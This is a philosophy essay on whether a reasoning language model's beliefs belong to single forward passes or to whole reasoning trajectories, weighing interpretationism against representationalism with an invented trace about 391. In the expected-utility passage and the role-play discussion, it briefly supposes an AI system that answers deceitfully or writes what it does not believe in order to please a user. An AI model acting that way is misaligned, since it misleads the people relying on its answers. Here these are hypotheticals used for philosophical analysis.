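# Whether Beliefs Belong to a Language Model's Whole Reasoning Process or to Its Single Steps: Interpretationism and Representationalism

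## How a reasoning model produces an answer, and what is being asked

Interpretationism and representationalism are two philosophical accounts of what it is to believe something. Philosophers developed both before language models existed, mostly with humans in mind. It is usually clear who the believer is when a human believes something, but not when the believer might be a reasoning model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because a single answer can take thousands of separate runs of one network. The belief that the answer expresses might belong to one of those runs, to the whole process from question to answer, or to the model across all its conversations. What the two accounts imply about this depends partly on how the model works.

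### From a text to its next token

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are the words, parts of words, numerals and punctuation marks in a fixed vocabulary. The network's weights are numbers, typically billions of them, that determine how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. Training sets these weights. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), an algorithm measures how far the network's predictions are from the actual next token, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. The weights stay fixed after training, including during ordinary conversations.

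A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) uses the example prompt "The cat sat on the". The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that initially carries information about that token alone. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, so the vector for "sat" may encode that "cat" was the subject. A second component then transforms each vector separately. From the last layer's vector for the final token, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including "mat" and "aardvark". The intermediate numbers, called activations, are temporary and depend on the text, whereas the weights persist and encode what the network learned in training.

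The pass ends with the probabilities, and a separate step called sampling picks a token. It may draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, or simply take the likeliest, which engineers call greedy decoding. The software adds the token to the text and runs the network again. In symbols, the model breaks the probability of a whole text into a product,

$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

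where $n$ is the number of tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. The sign $\prod$ means that the $n$ probabilities, one for each token, are multiplied together.

### What one pass leaves for the next

In practice, the software saves computation by not reprocessing the entire text for every new token. For the token at position $i$, each attention layer computes three vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights $a_{ij}$, and outputs the weighted average of the values, $o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j$. Since the computation for a token uses only that token and earlier ones, the token's keys and values do not change when the text grows. The software can therefore store them for reuse in the key-value cache.

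*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into two phases. In the first, the network processes the whole prompt at once, since all its tokens are already available. In the second, it generates one token per pass, and each pass takes in only the newest token and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache. For one model with 13 billion weights, Kwon and colleagues put the cache at 800 kilobytes per token, or up to 1.6 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens. The cache holds more than a list of words would, because the entries for a token also depend on everything before it. The same numeral therefore leaves different keys and values at the start and at the end of a text.

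Anyone who has the weights and the tokens can recompute the cache. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six small models of 135 million to 4 billion weights. Under greedy decoding, they generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, and the tokens were identical every time. According to the survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024), commercial systems discard the cache when a user's session goes idle and recompute all of it when the user comes back. However, *AnchorKV* (2026) reports a rounding effect that shifts the raw scores behind the probabilities by up to 1.25, enough to reverse the order of two closely matched tokens. Under matched conditions, a rebuilt cache still gave exactly the same scores as the original.

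The cache of keys and values speeds up generation but adds no information beyond what the tokens and weights already determine. Although these keys and values can be rebuilt, they still matter in addition to the text, because later passes depend on them whether the software stored them or recomputed them.

Reasoning models run on the same machinery, but developers put them through an extra stage of training to write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the answer. Millière and Buckner note that such models consistently do better on reasoning tasks, and that a trace makes it possible to solve some problems that no single pass can. The steps of these problems have to be done one after another. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out in one pass, but later passes can use any result that an earlier pass has put into the text. The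 trajectory is the whole process from prompt to answer, consisting of all the passes, their activations and the tokens they produce.

### An invented trace

Suppose that a user asks whether 391 is a prime number, one that no whole number divides except 1 and itself, and that a reasoning model writes:

> 391 looks prime. 7 × 55 = 385, remainder 6. 13 × 30 = 390, remainder 1. But 17 × 23 = 391. So 391 is not prime.

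This trace is invented, and much shorter than real ones. It takes perhaps forty passes, depending on how the vocabulary splits the numerals and signs. It contains a false first impression, two trial divisions that fail, one that succeeds, and the conclusion. If any of this involves belief, something has come to believe that 391 is not prime.

In philosophy, "belief" means the attitude we have when we take something to be the case, without implying faith or doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence that expresses the content. In the example, the attitude and the content are easy to identify, but the subject is not.

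A human case from the same entry helps distinguish a belief's bearer, its vehicle, and the time during which it is held. Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and, several days later, remembers the fact while watching a video about molluscs. The bearer of the belief is Kai. The vehicle, if there is one, is the physical state that carries the belief's content, which would be something in Kai's memory. Kai has had the belief since reading the sentence, although it came to mind again only during the video. Nobody would attribute the belief to Kai's memory trace or to the evening when Kai watched the video.

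The same three questions arise about the trace. The bearer of the belief might be a single pass, the trajectory, the conversation or the model, among other candidates. The vehicle might be a pattern of activations in one pass, something spread over the cache, or the written sentence "So 391 is not prime". The belief might start when the model writes that sentence, once it has written 17 × 23 = 391, or before the first division, if the network already had the answer and the written steps did not contribute to it.

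If the activations in the pass that runs after "So 391 is" carry the content that 391 is not prime, and raise the probability of "not" for that reason, then the belief has a vehicle inside that pass, and something holds the belief at that moment. It does not follow that the pass holds it, just as a runner can be in the lead during a single stride without the stride being in the lead. An argument from "the content is in this pass" to "this pass believes it" needs a further premise about what makes something a believer.

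If researchers find the content in the activations of one pass, they have learned something about the vehicle and the time, but the trajectory may still be the bearer. Conversely, a good argument that only trajectories have beliefs would leave open whether single passes carry contents. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar division. They treat questions about representation as primarily about the language model, and questions about dispositions to act as about the chatbot, the system that developers build by sampling from the model.

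### Occurrent belief, stored belief and inference

Kai's case also illustrates the distinction between occurrent and stored beliefs. A belief is occurrent while its content is active in thought, and stored (philosophers also say "standing" or "dispositional") when the person has it without thinking of it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model's stored representations would be in its weights, and its occurrent ones in the activations that a prompt produces. This simple mapping is useful, but the cache doesn't clearly fit either category, because keys and values from thirty passes ago are not part of the weights and may not be in active use either.

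Read at face value, the trace shows the model coming to believe partway through that 391 is not prime. One could object that the model believed this tacitly all along. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a third category, tacit belief, for things a person has never considered but would agree to at once, such as that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. On a common account, a tacit belief is one whose content follows quickly and easily from what the person already believes. That 391 is not prime follows from elementary arithmetic, but not quickly, at least for anyone who has to try 7 and 13 first. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that quickness is a matter of degree, so this account draws no sharp line, but someone who had to work through those divisions would ordinarily count as having found something out. The example is therefore a better test of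 the claim about trajectories than a fact the network could have stored in training.

A pass gives each possible next token a probability. Anyone can read these probabilities off, but they are different from the model's degrees of belief, if it has any. Suppose that after "So 391 is" the network gives "not" a probability of 0.97. That isn't the same as 97 per cent confidence that 391 is not prime, since a model could give "not" a high probability because the sentence is likely to continue that way in a story about a bad mathematician. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) that getting from the probability of a token to a degree of belief in a proposition is an intractable "bridging problem".

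Inference is the step from some beliefs to another because the first ones support it. "17 × 23 = 391, so 391 is not prime" is an example, if the second part is produced because the first supports it. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" is not an inference if the only reason for it is that the words usually go together. Philosophers disagree about what inference requires beyond this. In Millière and Buckner's survey, some accounts require the reasoner to take the premises to justify the conclusion, while others require only general procedures sensitive to the structure of the representations. On all of them, an inference has at least a premise and a conclusion. In the invented trace, these come from different passes. Inference therefore seems a better candidate than belief for something that only a longer process can have, although a short inference might fit inside a single pass,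 since its layers also run in order.

### The two views and the claim under test

Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best known, hold that a system believes something when the best way to make rational sense of its behaviour is to ascribe that belief to it, along with other beliefs and desires. The system's internal make-up matters only insofar as it produces that behaviour.

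Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that believing something requires an internal state with that content. They also hold that the state must play the causal role of a belief, for instance by being available for drawing inferences and working out how to get what one wants.

Both views are general, and neither is stated in terms of tokens or passes. The claim to test against them is that beliefs and inferences belong to whole trajectories and to nothing smaller or larger. It would be false if trajectories had no beliefs at all, and they may not. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world, but that the evidence is inconclusive on whether they have the stable dispositions to act that belief requires. The claim would also be false if single passes, or single sentences of the trace, had beliefs.

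The believer may instead be something larger than a trajectory. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the idea that each session with a language model produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, which would explain why the same model can behave so differently from one session to the next. Suppose the user gets the answer about 391 and then asks about 393 in the same conversation, starting a second trajectory. If each session has one agent, the believer is the same one as before and already knows about 391. If only trajectories have beliefs, the believer is a new one, with the earlier answer in its prompt.

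## The interpretationist case for ascribing beliefs to the trajectory

An interpretationist would identify what holds the belief that 391 is not prime by asking whose behaviour the belief helps to explain. This requires a standard for good explanations in terms of beliefs, and the main defenders of interpretationism set somewhat different standards.

### Dennett, Davidson and Lewis on interpretation

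In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

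Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. Someone in a bar might wrongly believe that there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one and that the stool is less than a yard away. For desires, we start with basic ones such as survival, food and comfort, and add whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. We start by assuming perfect rationality and lower the standard as circumstances require.

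On this account, a system is a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", and nothing more is required. A chess computer therefore counts as a believer. Dennett writes that it will not take your knight because it knows that it would then lose a rook. He still regards belief as objective, because the interpreter doesn't decide whether the stance works. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, describe a less realist consensus that Dennett saw emerging in 1987, which holds that there are strictly speaking no beliefs, although we cannot do without talking as if there were. The choice between pass and trajectory would then only be a choice between ways of talking.

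Davidson starts from a harder case, in which the interpreter doesn't know the speaker's language either. He explains in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that the interpreter's evidence cannot include detailed information about the speaker's beliefs, so the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs at the same time. To do this, the interpreter uses the principle of charity, looking for an interpretation on which the speaker is, by the interpreter's own standards, "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

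In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn (1986) objects that we can ascribe beliefs without charity. If interpretation had to be charitable, he argues, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds could not arise, which is absurd. This objection doesn't affect Davidson's more modest point that an interpreter needs a stretch of behaviour, because a single sentence leaves too many combinations of meaning and belief open. In the invented trace, an interpreter couldn't tell from the sentence "391 looks prime" alone whether the model is wrong about 391 or uses "prime" to mean "odd". The trial divisions that follow rule out the second reading.

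In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and nothing about his mind. He asks how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, and proposes six principles that a correct interpretation has to satisfy, more or less:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, with allowance for his own evidence and training.
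- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: his beliefs and desires about speech fit a convention of using sentences only when they are true.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from finite and reasonably simple rules.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

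If a system of beliefs and desires fits these principles well enough, it is Karl's.

Each ascription in Lewis's scheme specifies a person, a degree of belief, a time and a proposition. Because the person and the time are specified separately, Karl can change his mind and still be the same believer. Similarly, one trajectory could start out fairly confident that 391 is prime and end up almost certain that it isn't.

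Lewis also gives the interpreter more data than Davidson does. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Davidson's interpreter must work out the attitudes from the behavioural facts, whereas Lewis's can use all the physical facts, including those about internal mechanisms. This difference can matter a great deal for a machine such as Blockhead, Ned Block's imagined device that looks up every reply in a table.

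### Why beliefs and desires come as a package

Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definitions of belief and desire. On his account, people who desire that P are inclined to act in ways that would help bring about P if their beliefs were true. People who believe that P are inclined to act in ways that would help satisfy their desires if P and the rest of their beliefs were true. Because each state is defined in terms of the other, an interpreter can only ascribe the two together.

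A small calculation shows why. Lewis spells out his Rationalization principle in terms of expected utility, the average value of an act's possible results, weighted by how likely the agent takes each to be. What Karl does should be the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose a system has to answer "prime" or "not prime", and let $p$ be its degree of belief that 391 is not prime. If it values a true answer at 1 and a false one at 0, then

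$$EU(\text{"not prime"})=p,\qquad EU(\text{"prime"})=1-p,$$

and it should answer "not prime" whenever $p>\tfrac12$. If it wants to mislead, the values swap places, and the same answer is the rational one whenever $p<\tfrac12$. The answer "not prime" therefore fits an honest system that believes 391 is not prime and a deceitful one that believes it is. Only further behaviour can separate them. A deceitful system that believed 391 was prime would have a hard time producing two whole numbers that actually multiply to 391.

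A system without desires therefore has no beliefs either, however much information it carries. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that interpretationism has this consequence. They write that a language model could meet every condition on representation and still behave too disorganizedly to believe anything.

### An argument in four steps

Together these accounts suggest an argument that the belief about 391 belongs to the trajectory:

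1. A system believes whatever best rationalizes its behaviour, in combination with its desires.
2. A single forward pass yields one probability distribution, which is too little behaviour to rationalize.
3. A trajectory tries divisors, checks them, corrects its first impression and draws a conclusion, which is enough.
4. So the belief belongs to the trajectory and not to any of its passes.

The claim about single passes looks strong at first, because the output of one pass can fit very different desires. The pass that runs after "So 391 is" puts a high probability on "not", which fits a desire to answer truthfully, to mislead, or to write a story about a mathematician. The pass also doesn't choose the word, which is left to the sampling step.

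Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, considers whether we could at least treat a language model as an agent that wants to predict the next word. He replies that we would then have to credit it with very detailed beliefs about which words follow which in each context, and that we would predict its behavior no better than we could from the design stance. He is discussing whole models, but the point applies with more force to a single pass, which produces only a prediction of the next word.

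However, Stalnaker defines a belief as a disposition, so the amount of actual behaviour is the wrong measure. A woman lying awake in the dark believes as much as she does when she is up and talking. The network that put a high probability on "not" would also have responded to many other texts. After "391 divided by 17 is", for example, it might have put most of the probability on "23". If all these dispositions belonged to the pass, they would be rich enough to make it a believer.

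It is hard to see how these dispositions could belong to a single pass, because a pass is one run of the network over one text, and a run over a different text is a different pass. The disposition to respond to other texts belongs to the network, which persists between runs, just as flammability belongs to a match rather than to one striking of it. Some dispositions also depend on the context. If the text already contains "17 × 23 = 391", the network may be disposed to say that 391 is not prime when asked, and without that line it may not be. This disposition belongs to the network together with the text so far. It arises partway through the trace and can last after the answer is complete, for as long as the text stays in the context.

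Lewis's principle of Rationalization requires an interpreter to find good reasons for what a system does, and a single pass only produces one distribution. Lewis's data also include everything that happens inside a system, so someone might argue that the many internal facts about a pass are enough to ascribe beliefs to it. Those facts might favour one set of beliefs and desires over another, but they don't add any behaviour to rationalize.

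Counterfactual behaviour therefore does not support ascribing beliefs to the pass, but it also makes it harder to ascribe them to the trajectory. A trajectory is also a process, and one that started from another prompt would be a different trajectory. Defenders of the trajectory can answer that a process could have gone differently and still been the same process, as a football match could have had a different score. If the sampler had picked a wrong digit and the trace had read "13 × 30 = 391", later passes might have corrected the error, and it seems natural to call this a different course of the same trajectory. A pass cannot vary in this way, because the weights and the text determine its output. But the possible variations in a trajectory are much narrower than the range of dispositions that belief requires on Stalnaker's definition, which include responses to questions that nobody asked.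 Those dispositions are easier to assign to the network with the text in its context. The trajectory is then the part of that system's history in which it comes to believe that 391 is not prime.

The words "tries", "checks" and "corrects" weaken the description of what a trajectory does, because they already describe what agents do on purpose. Lewis warns against this. He counts the movement of Karl's fingers along certain paths as raw behaviour, but not Karl's signing a cheque, because calling it signing presupposes something about his intentions. The raw behaviour of a trajectory is a string of tokens, so to avoid circularity the claim has to be that we explain the string best by ascribing a goal and some beliefs. This is plausible for the invented trace. If we suppose that the system wants to know whether 391 is prime, and believes after the first two divisions that neither 7 nor 13 goes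 into it, we can predict that it will try another number and stop once it finds one that divides 391, without knowing any token probabilities.

### Whether only trajectories qualify

Even if the argument fully succeeds, it leaves open whether something larger than a trajectory also has beliefs, because none of its four steps rules out the conversation, the model or any character that the model plays. The same reasoning seems to support ascribing some beliefs to larger units.

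Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 eight questions about the novelist Balzac, including where he married, whether he was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where a woman called Sally should go to see the town where Balzac, her favourite author, was married. ChatGPT answered that he married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and its other answers were consistent with that. Frankish argues that we could only have predicted the general drift of these replies by ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. Each reply came from a separate trajectory, with the earlier exchanges in its prompt. The belief is useful as an explanation because it covers all eight replies, and an interpreter who ascribed a separate belief about Berdychiv to each trajectory would state the same thing eight times.

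He also asks what exactly the agent would be. He sets aside the abstract model type because abstract things have no causal power, assumes that the agent is a physical installation of the model, and mentions the short-lived activity in a single chat session as an alternative. In one of his trials, ChatGPT placed the wedding in Paris. Because its answers varied between trials, the session seems a better candidate than the installation, at least for this belief.

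For other beliefs, the model is the better candidate. If it names Paris as the capital of France in practically every conversation, then a belief ascribed to the model predicts all these answers. But in another conversation the same model might answer immediately, without a reasoning trace, that 391 is prime. Ascribing to the model a standing belief that 391 is not prime would then predict its answers badly, so an interpretationist should limit the ascription to conversations in which the division has appeared. An interpretationist can therefore ascribe different beliefs to different bearers, depending on how widely each belief is useful for prediction. Lewis wrote in his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that he had stated the problem of Karl in an "unduly individualistic way", one that would suit only a unique being. Trajectories are not unique either, because a model can produce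 any number of them.

Suppose a user asks the model to play a bad mathematician, and the character declares that 391 is prime. If each session has its own agent, the character believes that 391 is prime. Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the alternative that one system with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, is behind all the sessions and may write things it doesn't believe. That system would believe that 391 is not prime, if it would get the number right outside the game. If both readings predict the same sentences, the interpreter has to look for behaviour on which they differ, such as what happens when the user drops the game and asks for the correct answer.

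### The evidence from answers and from new names

The best-known recent argument that language models have beliefs, from Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025), starts from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. It correctly names the capital of France when asked, and when someone corrects it about who wrote a book, it acknowledges the correction and revises its reply. Their other premise is a network of conditionals. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it. Answering a question is a speech act, hence an action, and actions involve intentions, which involve goals. Whatever selects actions to reach its goals can reason. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

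This resembles interpretationism, but Cappelen and Dever treat such behaviour as evidence of beliefs, not as what having beliefs consists in. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility that he is innocent doesn't undermine the conclusion. For the same reason, they are unimpressed by thought experiments in which something behaves as we do without a mind, since these show that the evidence could mislead, which we already knew.

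The main objection is that the first premise begs the question, since a sceptic will deny that ChatGPT understands anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that humans are well over 99 per cent reliable at detecting minds, since we hardly ever mistake a person for a mindless thing or a refrigerator for a thinker. Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people only briefly if at all, and we have talked to current models for much longer.

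The reply is weaker than it seems, because people and refrigerators are both easy cases. Our accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well we judge a system trained on human text to produce more of the same. Cappelen and Dever consider a related worry, that we may really be detecting people and inferring minds from that. They answer that we readily ascribe mental states to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But authors write those creatures to have minds, so our success with them doesn't independently test our ability to detect minds. The argument is also about ChatGPT as a whole, and the case of the corrected author needs at least two answers in one conversation. So even if the argument works, it doesn't show that the trajectory in particular has the beliefs.

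Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), rely on narrower evidence and give a more exact standard. For them, the hypothesis that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions explains its behaviour well if it does well enough overall on three criteria: how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of independently specifiable circumstances they cover, and how easy they are to derive. An apple's desire to fall explains nothing, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has that desire. The hypothesis that ELIZA uses a lookup table predicts its behaviour more accurately and in more cases, including its mistakes, than the hypothesis that it has beliefs, desires and intentions.

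Lederman and Mahowald challenge the view that language models merely pass on human meanings, as a library or a photocopier does. They argue that this view accounts surprisingly well for most new text, because the words inherit their meanings from the training data and the model is sensitive to what makes whole sentences intelligible. New names are harder to explain. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and relate some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but if GPT-4 did the task properly, nobody in its training data had used the name for him. In a second case, which they describe but did not run, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters,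 names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them, and uses those names to describe the picture.

On a standard theory, introducing a name takes an intention to use it for something. A model with intentions could do this as people do. Those who deny that models have intentions have to find the intention elsewhere, and Lederman and Mahowald go through the options:

- Human feedback in training cannot be the source, because models without such training also write apparently meaningful text.
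- The makers' intentions vary in ways that seem irrelevant. One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure the probabilities of sentences.
- The user's intentions drop out if a random process happens to generate the prompt.
- The reader's intentions are the most promising source, but a theory built on them tends to give meaning to too much, such as a frog's croak that sounds like "rain" and reliably precedes it.

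One can reject the argument by denying that the new names refer to anything, even though they seem to. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply and claim only that their cases provide some evidence for attitudes in language models. This limited claim seems right, since denying that the names refer means giving up little more than an intuition about a few odd examples.

Still, the Robespierre case is more useful for deciding which unit has a belief or intention than the observation that ChatGPT answers questions. If GPT-4 intended the name for Robespierre, that intention has to explain both the invented name and the biographical details that come many passes later. The intention could also belong to this trajectory and nothing larger, because the same model might use "Marion Starlight" for someone else, or for nobody, in another conversation. This is about as close as the evidence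 comes to a belief or intention that fits only a trajectory.

### Whether producing text is acting

All these arguments assume that language models act, because on the interpretationist view a system that never acts has no behavior to rationalize. A plain language model only produces text, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can pick up a bag of crisps with a robotic arm when asked. They also argue that producing text is enough to count as acting, since much of human life now takes place in text, and a person whose whole life consisted of writing messages could obviously have beliefs and desires.

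Goldstein and Levinstein also cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues (2024), in which language models played economic games. One was the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. GPT-3 tended to make more generous proposals after it had played the responder. GPT-4 did not, but it asked for a smaller share as responder after it had been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that the models can use game theory to deal with other agents. The evidence is modest, because the earlier rounds in the prompt could also have changed the offers without any planning by the model.

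Frankish agrees that language models have many beliefs but thinks they have only one desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game, where the aim is to produce suitable replies to incoming text. A chess computer, similarly, wants only to play chess. In his view, language models don't want to inform, advise or warn anyone. People want such things because they are social creatures with needs, and a language model has no needs. Stalnaker's definition calls for desires as well as beliefs, but a single desire is enough, since a system that wants to play the chat game well has a reason to write that 391 is not prime if it believes that.

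Frankish credits people with a richer set of desires because they do many things besides talk, and most of what they do fits with what they say. The same reasoning supports the case for coding agents, which use a language model to carry out programming tasks with tools such as code editors and web browsers. Goldstein and Levinstein describe these agents as breaking a task into parts, writing code across several files, running tests and trying again when a test fails. The agents often write out a plan and then follow it. An interpretationist can naturally credit them with beliefs about the state of the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to carry out the plan. Their actions also start as text, but that text changes files, and the test results affect what the agents do next.

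Goldstein and Levinstein have three reservations. A coding agent gets its goals from the user's prompt. It starts each session afresh, so it doesn't build up lasting beliefs. Its dispositions may also be shallow, reflecting a mix of training, developer instructions and user instructions rather than a unified set of goals.

The origin of the goals should not trouble an interpretationist much. Employees also get many of their goals from others, and the theory requires only that the behaviour promote a goal. The blank slate objection counts against beliefs that last from one session to the next, and so against treating the model as the believer, but it allows for beliefs that last for one task. The patchwork objection is the most damaging of the three, because an interpretationist who finds no coherent set of desires cannot ascribe beliefs either. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open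 and propose varying the prompts around the same game to see whether a model's strategy stays the same.

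## The representationalist case for looking at internal states

Varying the prompts would give an interpretationist more behaviour to interpret. For a representationalist, behaviour is only evidence of belief, because something could act just as a believer would and still believe nothing. A believer also needs an internal state that has the right content and functions as a belief.

### Fodor's definition

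In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor stated the view as a general claim about organisms, attitudes and propositions. For belief, it comes to this:

$$O\text{ believes that }P\iff O\text{ bears }R\text{ to some }M\text{ that means that }P.$$

Here $O$ is the organism, $M$ is a symbol inside it, and $R$ is a functional relation. Whether $R$ holds depends on the symbol's causes and effects. Roughly, perception and inference produce the symbol, and it combines with desires to produce action. Philosophers sometimes describe this as having the symbol in a "belief box", but the box isn't a place in the brain. If the same symbol had the effects of a desire, the organism would want $P$ to be true and might not believe it.

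Fodor also held that a train of thought is a sequence of such symbols in which each causes the next. In the invented trace, a state meaning that 17 × 23 = 391 would have to cause a state meaning that 391 is not prime. It wouldn't be enough for the model to write the two sentences in that order. Fodor thought the symbols have a sentence-like structure too, but a representationalist doesn't have to accept this.

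### How a state can be wrong

The definition doesn't explain how a symbol gets its meaning. Any explanation has to allow for error, because beliefs can be false. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If a state meant whatever causes it, this one would mean "fly or bee", and the frog could never be wrong.

Fred Dretske's account starts from information of the kind that smoke carries about fire. On his definition, a state $s$ carries the information that $p$ only if $P(p\mid s)=1$, given suitable background conditions. A state therefore cannot carry false information, so Dretske had to explain separately how it can misrepresent. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, he held that a state represents that $p$ if it carried the information that $p$ while the subject was learning. After the learning period, the state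 misrepresents if it occurs when $p$ is false.

Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning stops. Language models do have such a point, since their weights stay fixed after training, but certainty is a demanding requirement for anything that learns from human text. Some later theorists only require the state to raise the probability of $p$. Neither definition gives a useful answer for 391, because it is a truth of arithmetic that 391 is not prime, and so the probability of this is 1 whatever state the network is in. Every state therefore carries this information on Dretske's definition, and no state does on the weaker one. We have to ask instead about a type of state that varies from number to number, such as one that occurs when the text is about a composite number but not when it is about a prime.

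Fodor's own account relies on how one causal connection depends on another. Zebras and cleverly painted mules both cause thoughts of zebras, but the mules do so only because zebras do. If zebras stopped causing the thought, the mules would stop too, whereas someone who learned to spot painted mules would still recognise zebras. The thought is therefore about zebras, and it is an error when a mule causes it.

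This works less well for a language model trained on text containing the word "zebra" but never exposed to zebras. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar worry about cats by pointing out that cats cause text about cats, which causes the activations. However, a trained network would keep responding to the word "zebra" even if the word lost its connection with zebras, which suggests that on Fodor's test its activations represent the word. A defender could reply that many different texts, including descriptions and translations, cause the same activations, and that these texts have zebras in common.

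Ruth Millikan explains content in terms of function. On her account, a signal's content is whatever must be true for responses to it to do what natural selection favoured them for. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. The slap means danger because taking cover helps only when there is danger. It would still mean danger if most slaps were false alarms, although such an unreliable signal wouldn't meet Dretske's standard.

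Accounts based on function can disagree about content. Toads snap at small, dark, moving objects, most of which are flies. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Karen Neander holds that the toad's internal state represents small, dark, moving objects, since toads evolved to respond to them. On Millikan's account, the state represents food, because snapping is useful when it gets the toad food. A toad that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet that isn't food is therefore wrong on Millikan's account but not on Neander's.

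Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection to give a network's states functions. Evolution depends on random mutations, whereas training pushes the weights towards lower error, but they don't think this difference matters. The function that training gives a particular state is harder to determine. Millière and Buckner note that next-token prediction favours states that track grammar, which is a property of text rather than of the world. They report an argument by Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning on human preferences can favour states that track the world, because it rewards factual accuracy.

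### Blockhead

The standard argument against judging by behaviour alone relies on a machine that Ned Block imagined and others later named Blockhead. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason. Block considers the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say to it. This view escapes several familiar objections to behaviourism. Paralysed people have the capacity even though they can't show it. Actors can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

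Block answers with an imagined machine that holds a typed conversation with a judge. Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. People can type only finitely many strings in that time, so the machine's builders can in principle collect every conversation in which one side sounds like an ordinary person. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge types, but it only looks replies up. Block concludes that it isn't intelligent, and that intelligence therefore depends on the processing behind the behaviour.

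He doesn't require the processing to resemble ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals, and whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

Software that printed a recording of the 391 trace token by token would be a much simpler version of Blockhead. It would appear to try 7 and 13 and then succeed with 17, but it wouldn't do any division. An interpretationist can exclude this software because it can't respond to other numbers, but that reason doesn't exclude Blockhead, which can.

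Interpretationists can reply that nobody could build Blockhead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ texts of 1,000 tokens. Even if only ten continuations made sense at each point, there would be $10^{1000}$ sensible texts, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason not to worry about Blockhead when interpreting real systems. It gives less support to the view that believing consists in behaving predictably as a believer would, because a claim about what belief is should also hold for machines that nobody can build.

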